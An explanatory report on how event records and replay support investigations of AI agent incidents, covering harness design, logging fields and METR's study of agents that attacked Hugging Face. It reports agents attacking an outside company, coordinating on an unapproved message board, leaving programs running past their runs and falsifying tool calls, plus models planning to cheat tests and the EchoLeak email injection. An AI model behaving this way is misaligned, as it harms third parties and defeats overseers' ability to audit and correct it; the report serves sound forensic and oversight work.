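# Event records and replay in the investigation of AI agent incidents

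## Agent runs and what an investigator asks about them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through actions such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or making payments. The model produces text, and ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions. When an agent causes harm, investigators must work out what it did and why, and most of their evidence is the events that this software stored during the run. The full set of stored events is called the event record. Replay is a loose term for several ways of reviewing the record or rerunning parts of the agent from it.

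*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an agent incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. Incidents vary widely in scale. In one, an agent with remote access to its user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. In another, in July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand how the agents had behaved. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

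### How a run works

An agent run is one execution of an agent on a task, from its first instruction to its last action. The harness is the program around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists things the harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back, how the run recovers from failures and when the run may stop.

A run is a cycle. The harness assembles an input from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model generates a reply, and this exchange is one model call. The reply is either a message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, which is an action for the harness to perform. The request is only structured text that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. "The model never runs anything on its own," according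 to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness performs the action, adds the result to the input and calls the model again.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a small example, a request to fix a program's failing tests. On the first pass, the model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. On the second, it requests the two relevant files. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply contains a sentence for the user and no tool call, so the run ends.

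Real runs can repeat this cycle hundreds of times, and what the model receives on each pass is harder to establish than the simple picture suggests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the user's message, Codex inserts a description of what shell commands may touch, any instructions from a configuration file, further instructions gathered from several sources, and a note of the current folder. OpenAI's server then decides the order of the tool descriptions and instructions and adds a system message whose content it controls. What the user typed may be a small part of the result, and even the harness's copy of its request lacks the server's changes. The assembled input is everything the model received in one model call.

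Long runs add a further difficulty, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces the earlier input with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that the user cannot read. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) makes a similar check on every pass, after it collects the tool result. Late in a run, the model may therefore be working from a condensed version of the start. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model generates before it answers or acts, and Codex receives only a readable summary of it with an encrypted version attached.

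Some tool calls also do not pass through the deployer's own program. Anthropic runs web searches and some code execution on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before a response comes back. The response usually lists what ran and what each operation returned.

A model's tool call is usually checked before it runs. In Anthropic's agent software, the deployer can approve some tools in advance, block others, require a person's approval, or install a small program that alters a call before it runs. If the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries something else. So a request in the record does not prove that the action took place, or that it took place in the form the model requested. One request can also lead to several actions. For example, sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)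 repeats a tool call that has timed out, waiting longer before each new attempt, and reports the timeout to the model only after the last attempt fails.

### An invented example: the refund on order 4417

In this invented example, a customer-service agent that can read orders and issue refunds receives a request to refund $80 on order 4417.

| Event | What happened |
|---|---|
| E1 | The request arrives: refund $80 on order 4417. |
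| E2 | The model requests a tool call to read the order. |
| E3 | The result comes back: the order is paid and not refunded. |
| E4 | The model requests a refund of $80. |
| E5 | The harness reports a timeout after 30 seconds. The payment service had in fact paid. |
| E6 | The model requests the refund again. |
| E7 | The result comes back: success. |
| E8 | The model tells the customer that $80 was refunded. |

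The customer received $160. The second sentence of E5 comes from outside the run. The transcript (the sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results of one run) records only the timeout at that point.

### The investigator's questions

Someone investigating the refund, or almost any other agent incident, wants to know what happened and in what order, what the agent saw, who or what authorised each action, what changed in the world, and why the agent acted as it did.

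The order of events is easy to establish in a run of eight events with a single agent, but it was hard to establish in the Hugging Face case, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. To tell which agent influenced which, an investigator needs to know who wrote before whom. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate the action times, and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.

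To establish what the agent saw, an investigator examines the assembled input, and the usual mistake is to rely on hindsight. The investigator can see from the payment service's books that the first $80 had gone out by E5, but the model's input at E6 contained an order marked as not refunded and a message about a timeout. An explanation of E6 has to start from that input.

Authorisation is easy to overlook because a successful call suggests that somebody allowed it. E1 covers one refund of $80. The eight events don't record who or what allowed E4 and E6. A person may have approved both, or a standing rule may have allowed any refund under $100, in which case nobody approved a total of $160. *Agentao* (2026), a harness design, avoids this gap by requiring an entry for the permission decision on every attempted tool call, separate from the entries for the call's start and end.

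To find out what changed in the world, an investigator looks for side effects, the changes that tool calls make outside the run. The transcript is misleading on this question, even though every line of it is genuine. It contains one timeout, one success and a closing message about $80, all consistent with one another, and only the payment service's own records show two payments. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and METR agreed to leave the extent of the security compromise out of METR's investigation, which concentrated on the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

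### Why the agent acted

The remaining question is the hardest, and the framework of Ezell and colleagues helps explain why. They draw on the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. They propose three groups of causes for agents.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, its learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and what Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding (code that this report counts as part of the harness). Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool that is unavailable or too powerful, or information that is missing, false or planted by an attacker. Cognitive errors are failures in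 how the agent responds to these factors, and Ezell and colleagues sort them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They use the term for observable flaws in outputs and behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of harm, but they arise from the system and the context. An investigator who concludes that the model misread a timeout therefore still has to find out what caused the misreading.

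The refund case has several possible causes. The model may have made an error of understanding by interpreting the timeout as a failed payment. Or it may have made an error of decision by sending the second request after writing out the risk of a double payment in its reasoning. The context may also have contributed, since the payment service was slow and the timeout message may not have indicated that the money could already have moved. In the wider system, the harness allowed a second refund on the same order, the system prompt may have had no guidance on timeouts, and training may have favoured finishing a task over checking it. Each of these explanations fits E1 to E8. Several could be true together, and each calls for a different repair, often by a different company.

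Evidence about the system is also mostly outside the run. Ezell and colleagues match kinds of information to the causes they help identify. They link system documentation and logs of changes between versions to system factors, which may be unclear from a transcript alone. Even full access does not guarantee an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the existing documentation, but it could only tentatively explain the problem as the possible combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

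The chain of thought is often informative, but it is also the easiest evidence to trust too much, because it reads like a statement of reasons. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models whose reasoning text contained a plan to cheat on a test before they carried it out, but they caution that this text does not always match the process that produces a model's actions. If the reasoning before E6 were "the refund failed, so try again", that would support the misunderstanding over the other explanations but would not prove it.

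The EchoLeak case shows how far an investigator can get without such material. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, which an email with hidden instructions could lead to disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From the public accounts, Ezell and colleagues identified a system factor (the software around the model failed to filter the malicious input or the harmful output) and a contextual one (an attacker could put text into the inbox). At the cognitive level, they could not tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures would seem to need different remedies.

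A more general obstacle is that the record alone is not enough to test a causal claim. Saying that the wording of the timeout message caused the second refund implies that the model would probably not have requested it with other wording. The record contains only the model's reply to the actual message, so testing the claim means running something again.

METR faced a version of this problem with about 1,300 transcripts containing unabridged chains of thought, far more evidence than most investigators will have. It still worded its finding on motive cautiously, saying the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the program that scored the agents' exercises, rather than to steal the answers. The investigation did not cover how such behaviour arose in training.

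### Three things called replay

Engineers use the word "replay" for three different operations, sometimes within one document. *PACE* (2026), a paper on security controls for agents, describes a replay that takes the model's stored outputs as given and checks the rest of the system's steps against them. It also describes a "live replay mode" that calls the model again. A statement that investigators "replayed the incident" could refer to either, and the two support quite different conclusions.

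Reading the record back means going through the stored events in order without running anything. *Agentao* uses "replay" in this basic sense, for a timeline of events to which the harness can only add. Reading back can show what happened and in what order only as far as the record is complete and accurate.

Playback means running the harness again with every model and tool response supplied from the record. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a playback system that stores each response and returns it when the same request comes up again, because a model may not generate the same reply twice. Playback can show how the harness handled the responses it received, including what input it would assemble from them for the next model call. In the refund case, it would supply the recorded timeout at E5 and the recorded second request at E6, and no money would move. It would not show why the model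 made the second request, since the model does not run.

In a rerun, the investigator sends a recorded input to the model again and lets it generate a new reply. A rerun can show what the model might do with that input, and many reruns from the same point, known as resampling, can show roughly how often. An investigator could take the assembled input that preceded E6, run it 100 times and count the requests for a second refund, then change the wording of the timeout message and count again. Comparing the counts would test the claim about the message, but they describe the model's tendencies and cannot show what happened in the run that cost $80.

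If a rerun goes past a single reply, someone has to decide how the tools will respond. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled one, which uses a frozen environment or fixed rules for tool responses. A live rerun may end differently because of the model or because the tool responses changed. Rerunning the refund live against the real payment service could also pay the customer a third time. A controlled rerun needs more than a list of the old responses, because the agent may request something it did not request before.

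A rerun also requires the model. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident.

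## What the record of a run must contain

Reading back, playback and reruns all start from the event record, so anything the harness failed to store during the run limits the whole investigation. A missing field usually goes unnoticed until someone needs it to investigate an incident. One way to judge a field in advance is to ask which questions an investigator could not answer without it.

### Fields for each model call

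The assembled input matters most, because without it nobody can establish what information the agent had. A copy of the user's request is not enough, since by E6 the input to the refund agent's model contained much more than the customer's message.

The system prompt and the tool definitions (the descriptions of the available tools) are parts of the assembled input, but they should have their own entries because the developer writes them and may change them from one day to the next. Ezell and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok. In May 2025 someone changed its system prompt to direct it towards a specific response on a political topic, and it began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator could not have explained these answers from the users' messages alone.

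Tool definitions can also mislead a model, since an attacker may hide instructions in the description of a harmless-looking tool. In the refund case, a warning that a refund may have gone through despite a timeout would naturally belong in the refund tool's definition. If the record lacks that definition, an investigator can't tell whether the model failed to follow such a warning or never received one.

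An investigator needs the model version to consult the right change log and rerun the right model. The name in the harness's request is often too vague for this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, has separate fields for the model requested (for example, "gpt-4") and the model that replied ("gpt-4-0613"). Labels for models that run on the deployer's own machines can be even vaguer. *Replayable Financial Agents* lists one model under an identifier ending in "latest" and warns that such local names do not identify a fixed set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

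Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how the model chooses among possible continuations of a text. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely continuations more often. An investigator who reruns E6 a hundred times at the wrong temperature may get a misleading count of second refunds. The record should therefore hold the values that the harness actually sent, which may differ from the intended ones. The logs behind *Replayable Financial Agents* give a temperature of zero for the Anthropic models in its experiments, but the requests omitted the setting, so those models ran at the provider's default.

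The last field for a model call is the full output, exactly as the model generated it, including the reasoning text where the provider supplies it. Ezell and colleagues list reasoning and responses among the few kinds of information relevant to system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors alike. The reason the model stopped generating is also worth storing, because a reply cut off by a length limit can look like a strange decision.

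Many agents use more than one model. A second model may check the first model's replies or summarise a long conversation, and the record must contain the same fields for each model.

### Fields for each tool call

For each tool call, the record needs the arguments passed to the tool and the result or error. Without the arguments, an investigator of the refund could see two calls to the refund tool but could not tell whether both were for $80 on order 4417. Since a harness can alter a call before performing it, the record should hold the arguments both as the model requested them and as the tool received them. The result has to be verbatim because it is evidence about the world and part of what the model saw next.

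Start and end times let an investigator match the run's actions to records that other people keep. Suppose the harness sent the first refund request at 14:02:00, stopped waiting at 14:02:30 and sent the second at 14:02:34. If the payment service logged a payment at 14:02:12, that payment came from the first request, provided the two clocks roughly agree. If the record contained only the order of events, the investigator would know that there were two payments but would have to guess which request caused each one. METR faced the same problem on a much larger scale when it estimated action times in the Hugging Face case.

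The credentials used for a call show who or what had the authority to make it. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how the agent gained access to each tool, whether through the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, an account the agent created for itself, or no credentials at all. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make it hard to attribute an action to a particular agent. If the refund agent and five human employees all issue refunds through one account, the payment service's books will show two refunds from that account but not who requested them. The record needs only an identifier for the credential, since a stored password would be a new risk.

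Ezell and colleagues also want details of the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Few logs of an agent's own activity would contain this, but in the refund case it is the field that would have exposed the error. The total refunded on order 4417 was $0 before E4, $80 by the end of E5 and $160 after E7. Some of this information is not in the agent's logs at all. Ezell and colleagues point out that when an agent operates a web browser, the stored snapshots may not show whether somebody agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

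### Fields for the run as a whole

The harness version identifies the program that assembled the model's inputs and carried out its tool calls. A fault in that program can look like a fault in the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because some of the terminal's error messages never reached it, which looks like carelessness if an investigator has only the model's replies.

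Permission decisions need their own entries because a call can succeed for many reasons. The piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a policy layer, separate from the model, make each decision and record it with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. The policy version is easy to forget, but the policy may change after the incident. If the deployer later lowers the limit for automatic refunds from $100 to $50, an investigator who checks E4 against the current policy could conclude that it should have stopped for approval, even though the policy in force at the time allowed it.

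For a human approval, the record should contain who approved, when, and what they were shown. An approver at E6 might have seen a prompt reading "Refund $80 on order 4417?" with no mention of the attempt 30 seconds earlier. That approval would be genuine, but it would hardly count as consent to refund $160 in total.

Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents, often called sub-agents. *Agentao* records which session started which sub-agent, whether the sub-agent completed, failed or was cancelled, and how the parent used its result. These links cover only the channels that the designers built, so they would have missed much of what mattered in the Hugging Face attack, in which agents influenced one another through a message board that nobody had approved. To trace that influence, the record must include what each agent read, when it read it and where the text came from.

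Retries need links to the attempts they follow for a similar reason. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends keeping the two distinguishable, because a later success can otherwise obscure the earlier attempt. If the refund agent's harness had repeated the timed-out call automatically, the transcript could have shown one request for $80 and one success, even though $160 had been paid out.

### Three published specifications

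None of three recent published specifications covers all these fields. Ezell and colleagues give the broadest list. They recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers for the user, session and component. They separate what a company should keep from what it should put in an incident report, where redacted logs may be enough. Their list is a proposal, and it has no separate entry for the permission decision on each call, although a deployer who logged every component as they recommend would probably capture it.

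*Agentao* is narrower and more exact. Its main rule is that every executed tool call must have a permission decision *e*<sub>d</sub>, a start *e*<sub>s</sub> and an end *e*<sub>t</sub>, in the order *e*<sub>d</sub> ≺ *e*<sub>s</sub> ≺ *e*<sub>t</sub>, where ≺ means "comes before" and the end may be a completion or a failure. If the policy denies a call or somebody cancels it, the record must contain a decision and a final "cancelled" entry, and the harness must not present the call as an ordinary success. Each call also has a stable identifier, so its entries can be matched even when model providers label calls differently. A program can check the main rule, for example by looking for a start without an end, which means that something is missing.

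The pseudocode in *Agentao* does not quite meet this standard. If the model's request is malformed, the harness returns an error and moves on without recording a decision. If the policy calls for human confirmation, the pseudocode records the decision to ask but not the person's answer. An investigator could infer that someone approved the call because it then started, but not who approved it. The software may record more than the pseudocode does, and the paper reports no measurements of how well the system works. The event rules also cover only tool calls, so a record could satisfy all of them without containing any model inputs.

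OpenTelemetry is the specification most likely to influence what ordinary companies store, because general monitoring tools already use it. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation such as a model call or a tool call. In April 2026, its conventions required only two fields for every model call, the type of operation and the name of the provider. They required others under some conditions, such as the type of error if the call failed. They recommended recording the temperature, the token counts and the name of the model that replied.

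In OpenTelemetry, the fields an investigator would open first were all optional: the system prompt, the input messages, the output messages, the tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. By default, OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, inputs or outputs because the content is large and often sensitive, privacy rules may apply, and the people who monitor performance may not be the people allowed to read customers' messages. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing content separately and keeping a reference on the span.

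These are good reasons for a monitoring tool, which is normally used to find slow or failing operations. But a developer may turn on monitoring and assume that it records the evidence an investigation would need. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows how a single line of code adds these spans to a Python program that calls OpenAI's models, but capturing prompts and replies requires a separate setting. Even with that setting on, the software may allow users to filter or shorten messages before storage. The result field of a tool span is meant for successful calls, while the span of a failed call has an error type such as "timeout". The exact wording of the message at E5 would therefore survive only in the input of the next model call, if the developer chose to store it.

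OpenTelemetry's list of attributes, *Gen AI*, includes the agent's name, identifier and version, but no field for a permission decision, a human approval or the credentials behind a call. A newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish similarly criticises the conventions for identifying which software ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. This may change. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21.

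| Field | Ezell and colleagues | *Agentao* | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled input | Store by default | No rule | Optional, off by default |
| Model output | Store by default, with reasoning | In the replay timeline | Optional, off by default |
| Model version | Exact version | No rule | Requested name if available, replying model recommended |
| Sampling settings | Include in incident reports | No rule | Recommended |
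| Tool arguments and results | Store by default | Start and end of every executed call | Optional, off by default |
| Permission decision | No separate entry | Every attempted call | No field |
| Credentials | How the agent gained access | No rule | No field |

### A test of completeness

A record is complete if an investigator can derive every input to the model from earlier events in the record or from a recorded outside observation. This test is stricter than checking a list of fields, because a record can contain every listed field and still omit, for example, any mention of a file that the harness inserted into the input.

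An outside observation is anything that entered the run from elsewhere, such as the user's message, a tool result, a configuration file or today's date. Nobody can calculate these afterwards, so the record must hold them as they arrived. The harness builds the rest of the input by arranging these observations and the model's earlier replies. The record passes at call *k* if *f*(*R*<sub>k</sub>) = *x*<sub>k</sub>, character for character, where *x*<sub>k</sub> is the assembled input of the *k*th model call, *R*<sub>k</sub> is everything stored up to that point, and *f* is the harness's procedure for assembling inputs. The harness version matters because it determines *f*.

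The comparison needs an independent trace of *x*<sub>k</sub>, preferably a full copy. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, is enough to show a mismatch but not which text is missing. If the provider's server adds material after the request has left the harness, as OpenAI's does for Codex, the deployer's record cannot pass the test unless the provider supplies that material.

The refund agent made four model calls, and the eight events fall short at every one of them.

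| Model call | New material in its input | What E1 to E8 supply |
|---|---|---|
| Leading to E2 | System prompt, tool definitions, customer's request | Only the request |
| Leading to E4 | Request to read the order, and the result | The gist of the result |
| Leading to E6 | First refund request, and the timeout message | The gist of the message |
| Leading to E8 | Second refund request, and the result | The word "success" |

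Judging the model's actions requires the exact wording of the tool results. If the full timeout message was "Request failed", the second refund was an understandable mistake. If it was "No response received; refund status unknown", the second refund was harder to excuse. Similarly, the complete result at E7 might have been "success, total refunded $160", in which case the model's closing message left out a fact that was in its input. To pass the test, the record needs verbatim results at E3, E5 and E7, and an opening event before E1 with the system prompt, the tool definitions, the model version, the sampling settings and the harness version.

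Even then it would lack the decisive fact that the payment service had paid at E5. The test covers only what reached the model, and news of the payment didn't. It would also miss a permission that the harness granted silently. Investigators can therefore use the test to establish what the agent saw, but they need the other fields to answer questions about authority and side effects.

Many simple logs hold only prompts and final answers. For this run, such a log would contain a request to refund $80 and a message that the agent had refunded $80, so a reviewer would see nothing wrong. If the customer or an auditor at the payment service then reported the double payment, the log would not show whether the model asked for the refund twice, the harness repeated the call on its own, or the payment service processed one request twice. Each of these faults would need a repair in a different program,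 possibly at a different company.

OpenTelemetry's default spans would do better on this point, as long as the developer had set up recording for the refund tool. They would show two calls to that tool, the first ending in a timeout error, which is nearly everything that happened. But they would include no order number, no amounts and none of the text the model was working from, so an investigator could not tell from them why the model made the second call.

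### What it costs to store every input

The usual objection to storing every assembled input is that the record becomes too large, because each input repeats the earlier conversation.

Take a run of 200 model calls in which each call adds 2,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The first input has 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 400,000. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × 20,100 = 40.2 million tokens.

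If the harness stores only what each call added, the total is 200 × 2,000 = 400,000 tokens, about a hundredth as much. The gap widens in longer runs because the total for whole inputs grows with the square of the number of calls, while the total for additions grows in proportion to it. At 400 calls, the totals are 160.4 million and 800,000 tokens.

Either amount is manageable for a single run. At about four characters a token, 40.2 million tokens come to some 160 megabytes of English text, against 1.6 megabytes for the additions. The difference would matter to a company with thousands of runs a day, which helps explain OpenTelemetry's caution. Its field for input messages holds the chat history sent to the model, so a developer who turns it on for every model call stores that history again each time.

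If each input is the previous one with something added at the end, storing only the additions loses nothing. An investigator can reconstruct the input of call 50 by joining the first 50 additions in order. The *f* in the completeness test is then just concatenation.

Joining the stored additions no longer reproduces the model's input once the harness has summarised earlier parts of the conversation. For example, if the harness replaces the first 200,000 tokens with a 4,000-token summary before call 101, and 2,000 tokens of new material follow, the input to call 101 is 6,000 tokens. An investigator who joins the stored additions would arrive at 202,000 tokens and conclude that the model still had all of that text. The mistake is easy to miss because every stored addition is authentic and the reconstructed conversation reads normally. The investigator could then, for instance, wrongly accuse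 the agent of disregarding an instruction from call 12 that the summary had dropped.

The investigator also cannot recreate the summary by running the summariser again, because a model usually writes it and may write a different one the second time. Simpler ways of shortening the input are easier to reproduce. If the harness always cuts tool results to their first 10,000 characters, anyone with the full results and the harness version can repeat the cut exactly.

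The remedy is to record the summary as an event. The harness stores its full text, a note of which messages it replaced, and the model call that produced it, then goes back to storing additions. In this example, storing the summary raises the total only from 400,000 tokens to 404,000, but somebody has to write the code to do it. In some products the harness receives the summary only in encrypted form, so the deployer can store it but can't read it.

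### Logs that lost their evidence

*Replayable Financial Agents* describes what can go wrong even when logs are kept to compare runs. The paper analyses 2,957 stored runs in which agents handled invented financial cases, for example by deciding whether to escalate a suspicious transaction. Each case ran three or eight times under the same configuration, to measure how often the agent made the same decisions and used the same tools in the same order.

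When the agent's decision changed from one run to the next, the program that managed the runs rewrote the log files for that case, with empty lists in place of the tool outputs. The rewritten records were still enough to compare decisions and tool names, but not to check whether the evidence the agent saw supported its answer. An investigator would most want to read the tool outputs in these inconsistent cases.

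An empty list is also worse than an absent one, because it can be mistaken for a real result. It could mean that the tools returned nothing, that the agent called no tools, or that the logging program failed to save the output. One model in the study, Granite 3.3, made no tool calls, so its empty sequences were accurate. The paper recommends keeping missing data distinguishable from an observed empty result, which in practice means using a separate marker for "not captured".

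The second fault was in the parser, the code that extracts a decision from the model's text. If it found no permitted answer, it supplied the last one on the task's list, which was "investigate" for the suspicious transactions and "quarantine" for a set of data errors. The stored decision looked the same either way, so the records don't show how often a model chose "quarantine" and how often the parser supplied it because the model's answer was unusable. The paper therefore reports agreement between "recorded decisions" and does not treat each one as a deliberate choice by the model.

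In one of its examples, an agent reviewed a record with a negative trade price three times, and all three stored decisions were "quarantine". The agent also called a tool that escalates the problem to a person, but only in the first run. The three decisions may reflect a stable judgment reached by different routes, or the parser may have supplied some of them by default. The model's raw output would settle the question, as would an extra log field recording whether the parser found an answer or supplied one.

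## Checking a record for gaps and false entries

A record can have every field described so far and still mislead an investigator. Whole runs may be missing, the order of events may be uncertain, and an entry may be false even though the harness stored exactly what it received. METR and Redwood Research found all of these faults in the Hugging Face case, and their report explains how they checked for them and where the checks fell short.

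### Two sources of evidence

The investigators had a set of transcripts, which grew to about 1,300 over three visits to OpenAI, and a copy of the message board, which came from a separate system. The agents had built the board inside Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software packages. An agent posted a message by creating a folder with the message as its name. Artifactory kept these folders in its own storage, with a time for each, so a message could survive there even if the transcript of the agent that wrote it did not.

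The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents used to mark a message. Most of these were fragments, because a folder name holds little text and an agent had to split a file across hundreds or thousands of entries to share it. After reassembling the fragments, METR counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, so there were about seventeen times as many marked entries as actual files and messages. Nearly a quarter of the reassembled files were incomplete or corrupted. The investigators examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher, partly through a random sample, and found nothing that looked like intentional communication.

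### Tracing messages to their authors

OpenAI collected the early transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a natural first step, but it finds only activity like what the searcher already knows about.

METR tested whether the set of transcripts was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The test depends on the board being a separate record, because a run's messages stay on the board even if its transcript is missing.

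Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR traced only three of these to the 285 transcripts, and OpenAI traced six with a more thorough search. A sample of 15 shows little more than that the set was incomplete, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to the set. Allowing for some missed matches, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. An investigation that relied on them alone would have missed more than two-thirds of it, and nothing in them would have revealed the gap.

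For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every transcript from the hacking exercises between July 7 and July 13 that contained the board's address. There were 1,196, some already in the earlier set. METR drew another 100 messages and repeated the test.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ended before the message appeared | 3 |
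| Found the agent, but a reset had erased the action | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found an agent that had probably written a program that sent the message | 1 |
| Found nothing | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. METR's text gives the number of messages traced to an agent only as six, while its breakdown lists seven. The error does not affect the result.

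METR concludes that the agents in its set produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it because some are missing parts. The sample strongly supports the lower figure. It supports the higher one less well, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

The test would also miss any agent that joined the attack without touching the board, because both the rule that selected the transcripts and the sample that checked them relied on that board. METR found agents communicating in other parts of Artifactory, through an outside file-sharing service and in Hugging Face datasets. Its scans suggest that these channels carried a small minority of the traffic, but the scans covered transcripts that OpenAI had selected because they mentioned the main board.

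The fuller set changed both METR's numbers and its understanding of the events. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the board, and the investigators at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had organised much of the work. They also discovered on that visit that some of the transcripts contained false entries.

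### Activity missing from inside a transcript

Most of the transcripts METR had were missing a small part of the run, partly because of container resets. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. A reset returned it to an earlier state and erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory, but any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. METR estimated this loss by a second method. Assuming that the resets whose length it couldn't judge were similar to those it could, it arrived at 7.5% of the agents' running time after they had found the board. METR considers that figure too high and puts the lost activity at 3–4%, which is consistent with the two messages in the sample.

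The other cause was truncation, where it is hard to tell whether anything is missing. In the sample, three messages appeared on the board about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after their agents' transcripts ended. A program that the agent had left running in the background sent the last one. The transcript may have broken off early, or the agent may have finished while its container kept running. The same uncertainty applies to a larger event. Around the start of July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the attack's central coordinators that METR had identified, and METR does not know why.

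In the refund case, a record that stopped at E7 could mean that the customer never received a reply, or that the harness failed to store it. A closing event would remove much of this doubt. If the harness ended every run with an entry recording why the run stopped, such as "finished", "cancelled" or "out of budget", a transcript without that entry would be visibly incomplete.

### Estimating when things happened

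OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. METR instead looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, such as by asking its operating system for the date or receiving a web server reply that contained the current time. A program extracted these readings and rejected any that conflicted with the run's start and end times or with the order of the transcript. For the early part of a run, METR sometimes added the time when the agent's first message appeared on the board.

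Between two readings, METR spread the entries evenly. If entry *a* has the time *t*<sub>a</sub> and entry *b* the time *t*<sub>b</sub>, the estimate for an entry *m* between them is

*t*<sub>m</sub> = *t*<sub>a</sub> + (*t*<sub>b</sub> − *t*<sub>a</sub>) × (*m* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

Suppose an agent learns that it is 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:20 at entry 140. Entry 110 is a quarter of the way along, so its estimated time is 14:05. The formula assumes that every entry took the same time, which is often untrue. If one command between entries 100 and 110 ran for 15 minutes, the other 39 steps shared the remaining five minutes, and entry 110 happened at about 14:16.

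To measure the error, the investigators hid one known reading at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst was off by only about 20 minutes.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, as METR acknowledges. Clock readings tend to come in clusters, so a hidden reading usually had a close neighbour, and the test left out the beginnings and ends of transcripts. METR also compared its estimates with 20 exact times from OpenAI. Ten were for clock readings, which METR had right to within a few seconds. The other ten were for actions between readings, and those estimates were accurate only to within a few minutes. METR expects some errors of hours in stretches with few readings.

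For an attack that lasted several days, this is enough to say which day a project began and which events led up to it, but not to settle who influenced whom in a quick exchange. METR's analysis flagged one falsified tool call that seemed to predate the board, well before agents began to share such techniques there. METR thinks this is a mistake, but could not tell whether the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event was not tampering at all. In the refund case, only 34 seconds separated the two requests, so an error of a few minutes would invalidate the analysis.

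### Sequence numbers and causal links

A sequence number is a counter that the harness attaches to each event and increases by one each time. It takes up a few bytes. If a transcript jumps from event 412 to event 431, the investigator knows that exactly 18 events are missing and where they belong. METR had to estimate how much it had lost from a sample of messages and an assumption about the length of resets. Sequence numbers also show the order of events within a run without a clock. The counter has to be kept outside the container, because a reset would return a counter inside it to an earlier value, and two different events could then have the same number.

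Sequence numbers do not help detect that the end of a transcript is missing. A transcript that stops at event 412 looks the same whether the run had 412 events or 500. Sequence numbers also do not give the order of events in different runs, because event 412 of one agent may have happened before or after event 98 of another.

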